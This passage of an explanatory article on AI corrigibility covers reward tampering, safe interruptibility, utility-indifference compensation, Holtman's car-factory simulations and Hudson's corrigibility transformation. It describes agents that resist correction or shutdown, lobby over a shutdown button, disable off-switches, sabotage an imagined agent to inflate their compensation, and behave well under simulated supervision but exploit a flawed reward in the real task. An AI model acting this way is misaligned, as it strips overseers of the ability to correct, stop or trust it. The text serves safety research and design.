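The incentive exists only when there is a later decision to influence. In the three-step episode, the agent has no reason to protect Θ₃, because it does not act after Θ₃ takes effect.

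This formalises an argument from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system pursue it too. The 2016 theorems specify that, for the argument to work, the agent has to anticipate how a modification will change its behaviour and judge the result by its present utility function. The ignorant agent fails the first condition and the hedonistic agent fails the second, so neither has this reason to preserve its goals.

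A designer might get such an agent without programming backward induction. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, may naturally be TI-considering. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, so its estimates can include the effects of changes in later behaviour.

### Three assumptions behind the claim

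Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence the reward function is to preserve it. Each assumption rules out certain arrows in the diagram.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other people or systems can inspect the function and respond to it. An agent might then install a more cooperative reward function to convince a potential partner that it will keep a bargain. It might also adopt one that heavily penalises giving in to blackmail, to deter anyone from trying it. In both cases the agent changes its goals because others' reactions to the change would serve its current goals.

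The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that once the agent knows the current state and its action, learning the present or past reward functions doesn't help it predict the next state. This condition fails if a user who wants diamonds is also likely to bring more of them to the board, because the user's corrections then help the agent predict where diamonds will appear. A TI-considering agent might alter its reward function to see how the user responds, since the response could reveal something useful for its present goal.

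Finally, rewards must be state-based. When today's reward function scores a future step, the score can depend on the state of the world at that step but not on which reward function is then in force. If today's function gave a bonus whenever tomorrow's function had a particular setting, the agent would have a direct reason to produce that setting. The bonus would restore the tampering path through Θ₂ to the reward. Some designs add such bonuses on purpose, to make agents accept updates.

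The last assumption needs care when the state covers the whole physical world, because the state then includes the computer that stores the reward function. For example, a function that rewards high numbers on a computer's display might assign a high reward to a change in its own program. The modeller has to separate the reward function's parameters from the features of the world the function is supposed to assess.

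The 2016 paper makes a similar assumption, which it calls modification-independence. Its theorem therefore shows that designers don't need to penalize self-modification. This is useful because some modifications are beneficial, and a rule that permits only those would be hard to write. Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems may not fully satisfy the assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how far each assumption holds and what follows if it doesn't.

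### When protection is wanted

According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that users can change it. Protection is useful when the function is already right and the main threats are faults or intruders. A TI-considering rover would avoid the rock that could damage its computer, and would also have reason to stop an attacker from installing a different reward function.

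The agent has the same reason to prevent a correction to its reward function as to prevent an accidental change. In the worked example, a wrong starting function gives the agent 3 from collecting rocks and −2 if the user corrects it, so avoiding the correction is worth 5. If the starting function is right but a fault would reverse both signs, the agent gets 2 from collecting diamonds and −3 if the fault occurs, so preventing the fault is also worth 5. The agent's objective does not distinguish the change the designers would welcome from the one they would not.

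The designers can compare the risks. Let p be the probability that the starting function is right, and q the probability that a fault will reverse a correct function. Assume that users would correct any wrong function, that a protective agent can block every change, and that the alternative is an agent that blocks none. Ignore the cost of the first move. A protective agent then improves the expected outcome by 5pq, because it prevents faults, and worsens it by 5(1 − p), because it prevents corrections. Protection is better only if

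pq > 1 − p.

If the designers are 90% sure of the starting function, protection is justified only if the probability of a fault is above about 11%. If they are 99% sure, the threshold falls to about 1%. This calculation leaves out any harm the agent does while defending its reward function, such as locking legitimate users out of a computer system. It also assumes that the intended task stays the same. Designers who expect to revise the task have a further reason not to build in this protection.

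## Planning as if the reward function will never change

Designers who are not sure of the starting reward function need an agent that lets users change it, as a TI-ignoring agent does. Like a TI-considering agent, it scores imagined futures with the current reward function. But it chooses each action as if it will keep optimizing that function until the end of the episode, even when the function is about to change. After a change, it plans with the new function and makes the same assumption again.

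### How the agent plans

Everitt and colleagues give the following algorithm. At each step t, the agent

1. observes the present state sₜ and the present reward function θₜ;
2. predicts, for every policy π it could follow from now on, the states that π would bring about if the agent kept following it;
3. adds up the rewards that θₜ gives those states, V(π) = E[R(Sₜ₊₁; θₜ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₜ) | sₜ, π]; and
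4. takes the first action of the policy with the highest V, then starts again from the new state.

This is simpler than the TI-considering calculation. The agent needs no backward induction and no forecast of later reward functions.

In the worked example, the starting signs are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Under those signs, the best second move is to collect three rocks, so the agent expects to do that whatever it does first.

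| First move | Expected second move | Value by the starting signs | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user | Three rocks | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Go round the user | Three rocks | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Set both to +1 | Three rocks | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The agent passes the user, who corrects the signs. It then plans again with the new signs and collects the two diamonds. Its forecast was wrong, and the diamonds are worth −2 by the signs it started with. But the outcome is worth 2 by the user's intended signs, compared with −1 for the standard agent and −3 for the TI-considering agent.

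The three totals differ only in the penalty for the first move. The standard agent accepted correction only if the penalty for going around the user was more than 1, and the TI-considering agent only if it was more than 5. The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction if there is any penalty at all, even with ten times as many rocks and diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues find that an optimal TI-ignoring agent on the full rocks-and-diamonds board gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or changing the parameter tiles. The layout helps, because the user's tile is directly below the agent's starting cell and the parameter tiles are at the edge of the board.

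### The path that disappears

The TI-considering agent had a reason to preserve its reward function because of the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The TI-ignoring objective has no arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, because the agent plans as if it will choose A₂ using Θ₁, which is already fixed when it chooses A₁. No path then runs from A₁ through Θ₂ to a reward, so the agent has no control incentive on the next reward function and gains nothing by editing or preserving it.

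The diagram of what the agent optimizes omits the arrow from Θ₂ to the second action, but in the world Θ₂ will still determine that action. Everitt and colleagues therefore mark the final state in their diagram as hypothetical, because it is the state that would follow if the reward function never changed. They warn that optimizing a hypothetical objective may restrict how designers can train the agent. For example, a training method that compares only the total rewards different policies received would also reflect the effects of any corrections that occurred along the way.

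Two of the three assumptions from the previous section are still necessary. The reward function must be private, which rules out the path Θ₂ → S₃ → R₃, and rewards must be state-based, which rules out Θ₂ → R₂.

The reward function no longer has to be uninformative, because a TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later actions will not depend on later reward functions. It therefore sees no use for any information they might contain.

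### Safely interruptible agents

The idea comes from research on a slightly different problem. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong consider an operator with a red button that temporarily overrides a robot's behaviour. They assume the reward function is correct and ask how to stop the interruptions from distorting what the robot learns. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the designers want it to bring in the boxes from outside first.

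Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. They call a policy safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually does as well as the policy that would be best if there were no interruptions. The agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

A two-state example shows why an agent that takes interruptions into account tends to avoid them. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2, it can stay for 1 per step, but an interruption sends it back to state 1 with a reward of 0. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, moving to state 2 and staying there is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the agent is interrupted at least half the time in state 2, the same plan is worth at most 1.75. Staying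 in state 1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that maximizes the reward it will actually receive never enters state 2, where the operator can interrupt it.

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, avoids this problem. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. When an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

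r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the weight on later rewards and the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state. It uses the best next action even if an interruption prevents the agent from taking it. In the two-state example, the estimate for moving to state 2 approaches 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, and the estimate for staying in state 1 approaches 0.9 + ½ × 2 = 1.9. The agent moves to state 2, however often the operator interrupts it there.

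SARSA instead moves its estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next. Interruptions lower its estimate for moving to state 2, so it learns to stay in state 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that SARSA is not unless it draws a′ from the agent's own policy, ignoring the interruption. A further proof covers an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself.

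These guarantees apply in the limit of endless learning. For Q-learning, the environment must also be finite and let the agent get from any state to any other, so the guarantee doesn't cover environments where accidents can be irreversible. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, which it couldn't do if the button always worked. The button therefore has to fail at random, with its reliability rising towards 100% as learning continues. Under the schedule in the proof for the idealized agent, a press would work only about 93% of the time after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether reliability could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

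*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that when there are several agents, interruptions may change the joint policy they learn. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy while following another, and the paper again describes them as good candidates for safe interruptibility.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any rule that replaces the actions an agent selects. They prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without replacements, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The result for SARSA depends on which action it uses to update its estimates. "Virtual" SARSA uses an action drawn from its own policy and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. "Empirical" SARSA uses the action that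 was executed, so when it converges, its policy allows for future replacements. Both versions are on-policy, so the distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms does not predict which agents ignore interventions. In a gridworld with an off switch, Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone, while empirical SARSA disabled it. In another gridworld, where a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made most later actions random, Q-learning and virtual SARSA drank it and empirical SARSA did not.

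These proofs concern algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily have the same property. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, in another small environment. It behaved differently from the other algorithms, and they left a full explanation to later work.

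### When the user is out of the way

In the worked example, the agent passes the user because that route has the smallest penalty. If the user instead stands off the route, the agent loses 0.5 reward by visiting and nothing by staying away. Setting both parameters to +1 still loses it 0.5. The agent again expects to collect three rocks whatever it does first, so it values visiting the user at 2.5, editing the parameters at 2.5, and staying away at 3.

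The agent stays away from the user and collects the rocks, which are worth −3 by the user's intended signs. If it had visited the user, it would have collected the diamonds and scored 1.5, which is 2 for the diamonds minus 0.5 for the visit. The agent avoids losing half a point on its first move but leaves the user 4.5 points worse off. The change in layout reverses the outcome because the agent gives no weight to the correction itself.

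If the designers rely on the agent visiting the user, staying away counts as tampering even though the agent has no incentive to tamper. The path test still correctly shows that the agent has no control incentive on its reward function. The agent stays away to avoid the walk, and the function stays wrong as a side effect.

Terminology varies. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls acting as if a change will not happen "ignorance", and uses "indifference" for designs that adjust the reward function so that the agent neither gains nor loses from the change. Compensation terms, which the next section covers, are a form of indifference in this sense. TI-ignoring agents are also indifferent to correction in the ordinary sense, because a correction doesn't change their expected score.

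*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists several gaps in designs that make an agent indifferent to shutdown. It classes interruptibility as a variant of these designs. An agent built this way need not preserve equipment that is used only during shutdown, make sure it receives the right instructions, or avoid building other agents that resist correction. The paper contrasts this with an influential 2015 definition, under which a corrigible agent must at least tolerate correction and preferably assist it. Such an agent should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them.

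The TI-ignoring agent has the same gaps. Suppose users send their updates by radio, so the agent doesn't have to visit anyone. The agent will switch off the receiver if that saves a little power and it doesn't need the receiver for its present task. If the agent builds a helper to collect rocks, it has no reason to let users correct the helper, because it doesn't expect them to want anything but rocks.

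Designers can avoid some of these problems by placing the correction channel where the agent will use it anyway. In the worked example, the agent visits the user whenever doing so takes less effort than the alternatives. The receiver could also carry data the agent needs for its current task. These arrangements have to keep working when the environment changes, since the agent will take an easier way around the channel if one appears.

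### Wasted work and missing preparation

A TI-ignoring agent does not expect corrections, so it may put work into plans that it will soon abandon, such as filling the goal area with rocks that it later has to remove.

A variation on the worked example, with the user back on the route, shows how planning this way can lead to a worse result. Suppose the agent can give up 1 point to fetch a cart on its way past the user, and the cart lets it collect five rocks instead of three. The agent expects 5 − 1 = 4 points with the cart and 3 without it, so it fetches the cart. The user then corrects the signs, and the agent collects two diamonds. It didn't need the cart for these, so the result is worth 2 − 1 = 1 point instead of the 2 it would have been worth without the cart.

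The agent may also destroy something it will need after the correction. Suppose there are two ways past the user: a careful route with a penalty of 0.1, and a shortcut with no penalty that crushes both diamonds. The agent expects to collect only rocks, so it takes the shortcut. After the correction, with no diamonds left, the best it can do is leave the rocks alone, for a total of 0. The careful route would have given it 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. An agent that considered several possible future reward functions would have a reason to avoid crushing the diamonds.

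The user's correction was entirely predictable in these examples, but the agent did not use this information when planning. Orseau and Armstrong identify a similar problem with scheduled interruptions. If an operator stops a robot for an hour every night at 2 a.m., the robot should not resist, but it should also avoid leaving a delicate job half done when it is stopped. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

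When a human can override an agent's decisions, an agent that ignores what it knows about the overrides will also generally do worse, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) observes. Langlois and Everitt measured this in a test of supervision. An agent could earn 2 by completing a real task properly or 3 by exploiting a flaw in its reward function. The supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and, if it exploited the flaw there, aborted the real task for a reward of −3. Q-learning and virtual SARSA learned to attempt the exploit in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept aborting the real task.

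An evolutionary algorithm that selected policies by total reward learned to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably preferable, despite their lower reward, because their repeated attempts to exploit the flaw make the faulty reward function obvious to the supervisor.

An agent that doesn't resist an intervention can still perform badly afterwards. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone whose navigation policy keeps a memory of what it has observed. During an override, another controller steered the drone while the policy's memory kept updating, which made collisions more likely once the policy regained control. Three redesigned policies received information about the interruption,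 and the best of them reduced these collisions by 74% without harming performance on uninterrupted flights. The overrides changed the drone's actions and not its reward function, so the result is only indirect evidence about correcting a reward function. It does show that designers may need to prepare an agent for an intervention as well as remove its reasons to resist.

### Accidents and attacks

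A TI-ignoring agent also does nothing to protect a correct reward function. Suppose the signs are right from the start, but a fault will reverse both before the second move unless the agent gives up 0.1 of reward to prevent it. The agent expects to collect two diamonds in either case, so it values preventing the fault at 1.9 and allowing it at 2. It allows the fault and collects three rocks, worth −3 by the intended signs. A TI-considering agent would prevent the fault, because it foresees collecting the rocks and values that outcome at −3.

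The result is the same if an attacker reverses the signs. The agent has no reason to stop the attacker, raise an alarm or restore the old function, and after the attack it pursues the new one. The agent may also change the function, for example by taking a route that happens to cross a parameter tile.

Designers therefore have to protect the reward function by other means, such as access controls for updates and backups of the program. If getting past such a barrier takes even a little effort, a TI-ignoring agent will stay out unless getting past it serves some other purpose.

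## Compensating the agent for updates or rewarding it for accepting them

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections because its plans leave them out. An agent that foresees a correction will also accept it if accepting pays at least as well as avoiding it, and designers can try to arrange this by adjusting the payoff. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined the simplest case, a button that shuts the agent down. They wanted an agent that would

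1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. have no incentive to prevent the press;
3. have no incentive to cause it;
4. build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands; and
5. otherwise pursue its normal task.

Soares and colleagues model an agent that acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. The agent receives its normal payoff if they haven't and a fixed payoff for shutting down if they have. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss on its task to make a press less likely if the shutdown payoff is too low, and more likely if it is too high.

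Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the shutdown button half the time. The agent can change that probability to 10% or 90%, but interfering reduces the task's value to 9. If shutting down gives the agent c, leaving the programmers alone is worth 5 + 0.5c. Discouraging them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is more whenever c is below 7.75. Provoking them is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is more whenever c is above 10.25. The agent therefore has no reason to interfere when c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering reduced the task's value by less, this range would shrink towards 10, the amount the agent would have received without the press.

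An agent that gains from being shut down can be as dangerous as one that resists shutdown. If it can't reach the shutdown button, it might do deliberate harm to convince the programmers to press it. Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for manipulation because, like the patches Demski described, these penalties cover only known tricks. The agent would still have a reason to search for others, and Soares and colleagues think it unwise to run that search even if the designers expect it to fail.

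### Paying the agent the difference

In a longer task, what the agent loses by shutting down depends on what it has already done, so the designers can't fix the right payoff in advance. The usual solution is to calculate it when the change happens. The idea goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a person with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of defection. A capable system could respond by taking control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the detonation.

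Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, set out the calculation. When the reward function changes from R to R′, the agent receives a one-off compensation of

C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the most the agent could still expect to earn from its present situation if R stayed in force, and V(R′) is what it expects to earn under R′. The compensation C makes up the difference, so before the change the agent expects V(R′) + C = V*(R) from then on, whatever R′ is. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for R until the change and for R′ afterwards.

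One example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. It loses a point if a spot check finds a mistake and gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the customers are under age, but staff check only 1% of them. The robot earns about 0.50 points per customer if it gives wristbands to people who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone. If it is compensated when it moves from the door to the bar, the later drinks no longer affect its choice at the door, and it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

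In the worked example, the agent can earn 3 from rocks if the signs don't change. The compensation for the user's correction is 3 − 2 = 1, because the corrected agent will earn 2 from diamonds. For self-editing, the compensation is 3 − 5 = −2.

| First move | Reward at the second move | Compensation | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Go round the user | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
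| Set both to +1 | 5 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The agent passes the user and collects the diamonds. Its totals are the same as the TI-ignoring agent's, but this agent correctly foresees that it will collect diamonds. It will also stay away from a user who stands off its route, for the same reason as before.

The compensation has to cover every way the reward function can change. If the designers apply it only to the user's corrections, editing the parameters is again worth 4.5, so the agent edits them. The compensation also has to be calculated accurately. If the program calculates 2.4 for the lost rocks instead of 3, accepting the correction is worth only 2.4, and the agent goes round the user. If it calculates 4, the agent gains an extra point from any change to the reward function, so it has a reason to cause a change.

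With compensation, the agent's action still affects its payoff through the reward function, but the compensation adds a second effect that cancels the first. A reviewer therefore has to check the sizes of the two effects as well as the arrows in the causal diagram.

The agent also has little reason to keep the compensation. Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires an agent to want to preserve the switch between its two goals, even if it can modify itself, but Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting C. They suggest subtracting slightly less, (1 − ε)V(R′), so that the compensation is worth keeping. In the worked example, this makes the correction worth 3 + 2ε and self-editing worth 2.5 + 5ε. The agent still prefers the correction if ε is below 1/6, but above that it edits its own parameters.

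### Lobbying in a simulated car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested compensation on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 until the public presses a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 afterwards. Electric cars always earn 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps, but the agent can build nine cars instead of ten in any step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, it lobbied for a later press whenever lobbying had any effect.

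Holtman first tried changing the reward for electric cars after the button press. The agent stopped lobbying when this reward was 2, but it lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5 and for an earlier one when it was 2.5, much as the theorems of Soares and colleagues would suggest. Compensation calculated at the moment of the press stopped the lobbying at every strength shown, without tuning the reward.

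The agent's incentives depend on the moment from which the compensation is calculated. Soares and colleagues had considered a version based on what the agent's previous action would have earned if nobody had pressed the button. Holtman simulated an agent that can build a small arm to press the button if the agent loses a bet, and then bet a step's production for either 20 cars or none. Under the version Soares and colleagues considered, the agent bet even with a 30% chance of winning. The button goes unpressed only if the agent wins, so this compensation pays it as a winner even when it loses. Holtman's version starts the calculation after the press, when the agent has already lost the cars.

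Holtman's agent is TI-considering, so it has some incentive to protect its reward function, including the part that takes over after the press, but a large enough offer can outweigh that incentive. When Holtman offered the agent extra petrol cars for deleting its compensation, it refused four but accepted six, and then lobbied to postpone the press. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the function, it accepted only when the offer exceeded 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that such a large penalty could make an agent devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely dangers, such as meteorites, and give in to anyone who threatened to alter its reward function.

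Before the press, the agent plans as if it will go on making petrol cars. In one simulation, it stopped production just before the press to improve the petrol line and never used the improvement. In another, it would not give up a single car to save the equipment it needed for electric cars, and after the equipment failed it produced nothing. Holtman fixed this by adding a large penalty whenever the agent would be unable to do reasonably well after a press. The penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

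With that penalty, the agent also preferred to build a second petrol-car line that it could stop. The protection doesn't extend to a line that makes only petrol engines, because the reward function after the press counts finished cars.

### Sabotaging an imaginary agent

Holtman found that proving the design worked required an extra assumption, that the world responds in the same way whichever reward function the agent's computer holds. If this assumption fails, the agent can raise its own compensation.

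The compensation formula subtracts what an imagined version of the agent, with only the new reward function, would earn. The agent can therefore increase its compensation by building a device that slows down production if it detects an agent with only that function. The device never acts on the real agent, which still has the complete function, including the compensation. In the calculation, however, the device reduces what the imagined agent earns, so less is subtracted.

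In the worked example, the compensation for the user's correction is 3 − 2 because the imagined agent collects two diamonds. If the real agent could make the imagined one collect nothing, it would receive 3 − 0 = 3 in compensation as well as 2 for its own diamonds, so being corrected would be worth 5 instead of 3. Holtman's simulated agent built the device when it could, then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the extra compensation sooner.

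One defence is to shield the agent's computer so that no device can tell which function it holds. This might not stop an agent with a mistaken model of physics, because the agent only has to expect the device to work. Holtman prefers to change the calculation. The imagined agent chooses actions by the new function alone but keeps the complete reward function in its computer, so the device has nothing to detect. The proof then needs only one main assumption, that the agent can keep its reward function intact. The case where an attacker can overcome the agent's defences remains an open problem.

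### Making refusal free

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different approach that doesn't require balancing two reward functions. Here a corrigible goal is one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes requested through designated channels, which is narrower than the active assistance Soares and colleagues hoped for. The transformation starts with an existing goal, made up of a reward function and a discount on later rewards, and builds a new goal in five steps:

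1. With every action, let the agent choose whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives through a designated channel. Refusing costs nothing.
2. Predict how much reward the original goal would give if the agent took the action, refused any update and went on pursuing that goal.
3. Use this prediction as the reward for the action, whether the agent accepts or refuses.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, if the agent accepts.
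5. Give the reward as soon as the agent selects the action, and ignore all later rewards.

If Q(s, a, refuse) is the prediction for action a in state s, the rewards are

R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ.

Because the agent can refuse an update without penalty, it has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent one by other means. The option to refuse would, on its own, produce an agent that refused every update. Scoring acceptance as if the agent had refused makes the two choices equally good, and the bonus then makes acceptance better. The agent receives the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no update arrives, so it can't earn more by provoking one.

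The agent optimizes only one step ahead, so it doesn't consider how an accepted update will affect its later rewards. Its actions can still take the future into account because each prediction covers the rest of the task.

In the worked example, the agent predicts each outcome using the starting signs.

| First move | Predicted total if it refuses updates | Score if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the user | 3 | 3 + δ |
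| Go round the user | 2.5 | 2.5 + δ |
| Set both to +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 + δ |

If the agent passed the user and refused the correction, it would collect three rocks. Editing the parameters is worth less. Refusal applies only to changes made through the user's channel, so the edit would still take effect, and the agent would collect all five objects, worth 1 by the starting signs before the cost. The agent therefore passes the user, accepts the correction and collects the diamonds.

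The transformation also keeps some protection against accidents. Suppose the signs are right from the start, but a fault will reverse them unless the agent gives up 0.1. The TI-ignoring agent allowed the fault, but the transformed agent prevents it because it predicts 1.9 if it does and −3 if it doesn't. For the same reason, it may resist a legitimate change made in a way the designers forgot to designate, such as an engineer editing the program directly.

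### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson proves that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any original goal whose rewards don't depend on which goal the agent holds. This condition resembles the earlier requirement that rewards be state-based. The proof works because an update the agent refuses has no effect, so refusing has the same predicted value whether or not updates would otherwise go through. The ranking of the actions is therefore also the same.

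A further condition is that, apart from changes to the goal itself, an action must have the same consequences whichever goal the agent holds. The earlier assumption of a private reward function required much the same. Under this condition, the transformed agent can score as well on the original goal, up to the first update request, as an agent pursuing that goal directly. Hudson expects violations in practice to favour the transformed agent, since people may be more willing to cooperate with an agent they can correct.

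Hudson argues that earlier designs either don't work for many goals or reduce performance. Hudson objects that safe interruptibility needs a model whose state excludes the agent and the shutdown signals, and finds a similar problem in a later compensation design by Holtman. That objection does not directly apply to the car-factory design, which places the reward function inside the simulated world. Hudson also criticizes a 2025 proposal by Thornley, under which an agent compares only histories of the same length and so won't give anything up to extend its operation. According to Hudson, this proposal can reduce performance and treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

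### Two gridworld tests

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32. Each tile has a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown, and the agent can disable each with a separate button. Only one tile is a designated channel. The agent should disable the other tile, cross the designated one and accept any request it receives there. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. The results below are for the designated tile when both tiles were active at the start.

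| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |

The transformed agents accepted requests about as often as the tile made them. When the tile was inactive, they always reached the goal. Most of the agents that couldn't refuse disabled the tile instead, so simply banning refusal is not enough.

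The agents offered the large reward usually refused to shut down on request, even though doing so earned four times as much reward as reaching the goal. Hudson had first trained all the agents on examples of refusing shutdown, and the large-reward agents apparently didn't learn to do otherwise. The comparison therefore reflects both what each method rewarded and how easily agents learned under it.

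In the second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98% of updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while standard agents accepted about 5%. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, with agents accepting 96% of updates, but they accepted only 74% when fruit was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, while standard agents picked 7.82.

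Hudson also found that describing the transformed goal in a prompt greatly reduced language models' attempts to disable or evade a monitor, although the prompt itself told them not to disable it.

### Free prevention and unsound predictions

The transformation discourages an agent from preventing an update only if preventing it loses the agent some reward. If going round the user in the worked example lost no reward, it would score 3 + δ, the same as passing the user, and the agent might do either. If going round were slightly quicker, the agent would choose it. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel always loses the agent at least a little reward.

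Compensation has the same limit. In Holtman's car factory, the agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduced that step's production by 1%, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and interfered if production rose by 1%.

The predictions also have to assume that refusing a correction works and carries no penalty. Suppose the agent expects that if it refuses a user's correction, the user will cut the power and leave it with nothing. Its prediction for passing the user then falls from 3 to 0, so it goes around the user, which scores 2.5. It does this even though it would have accepted the correction, because the scores depend on what would have happened if it had refused.

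For any single action, a prediction error can't make the agent prefer refusing an update, because the same prediction appears in both scores. Errors can still affect which action it takes. If the agent undervalues passing the user by more than 0.5, it goes round the user and never receives the update, even though it would have accepted it.

In complex environments, a trained predictor has to supply these values. It can learn from either choice when no update arrives, but it can learn what happens after the agent refuses an update only if some updates fail to go through. Hudson suggests letting a decision to accept take effect only some of the time during training. Safely interruptible agents needed a similar arrangement for the operator's button.

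A predictor trained for accuracy may also favour actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two predictors compete, so that neither gains from influencing the choice of action. Separately, the agent might alter the predictor to get higher scores. Giving the reward before the action takes effect removes this incentive, because the alteration would come too late to change the score.

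An agent could still create another agent that resists correction. Hudson extends the transformation to let the agent refuse updates to the agents it creates, and to penalize it for creating any that aren't corrigible. The penalty is larger than any possible gain in predicted reward. Hudson assumes here that the designers know which actions create such agents, and leaves a full definition to later work.

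## Learning the intended reward as a hidden quantity

Compensation and Hudson's transformation both leave the agent optimizing an implemented reward function, so designers have to set the payoffs carefully to keep the agent from treating corrections as losses. Direct learning uses no implemented reward function. The agent's payoff at each step is R(Sₜ; Θ∗), where Θ∗ is the intended reward function. The agent cannot observe Θ∗, but what users say and do is evidence about it. A correction gives the agent more information about the goal it already has, so an agent that plans ahead has a reason to seek corrections.

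### How the agent plans

The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each reward function the users might intend. It also needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of the states and user data it might observe if a particular function were the intended one. In the algorithm that Everitt and colleagues set out, the agent

1. predicts, for each policy, the complete episodes that might follow, including the data users would provide along the way;
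2. works out what it would believe about Θ∗ after each of those episodes, using Bayes' rule, P(θ∗ | episode) ∝ P(θ∗) × P(states, data | θ∗, actions);
3. scores the states in each episode by their expected reward under those beliefs, and averages the scores over the episodes; and
4. takes the first action of the policy with the highest average, then starts again with whatever it observes.

In the worked example, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants rocks and not diamonds, or diamonds and not rocks. Three rocks are then worth 3 in the first case and −3 in the second, two diamonds −2 and 2, and all five objects 1 and −1, so each option for the second move is worth 0 on average. An agent that knows which the user wants can collect three rocks in the first case and two diamonds in the second, for an average of 2.5.

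| First move | Second move | Expected value | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user | Whichever the user wants | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Go round the user | A guess | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Set both to +1 | A guess | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent passes the user, learns that the user wants diamonds and collects them. It gains nothing by editing the parameters because they no longer affect its payoff. The agent also visits the user when the user is off its route, since 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 is better than 0. The TI-ignoring agent and the compensated agent both stayed away in that case.

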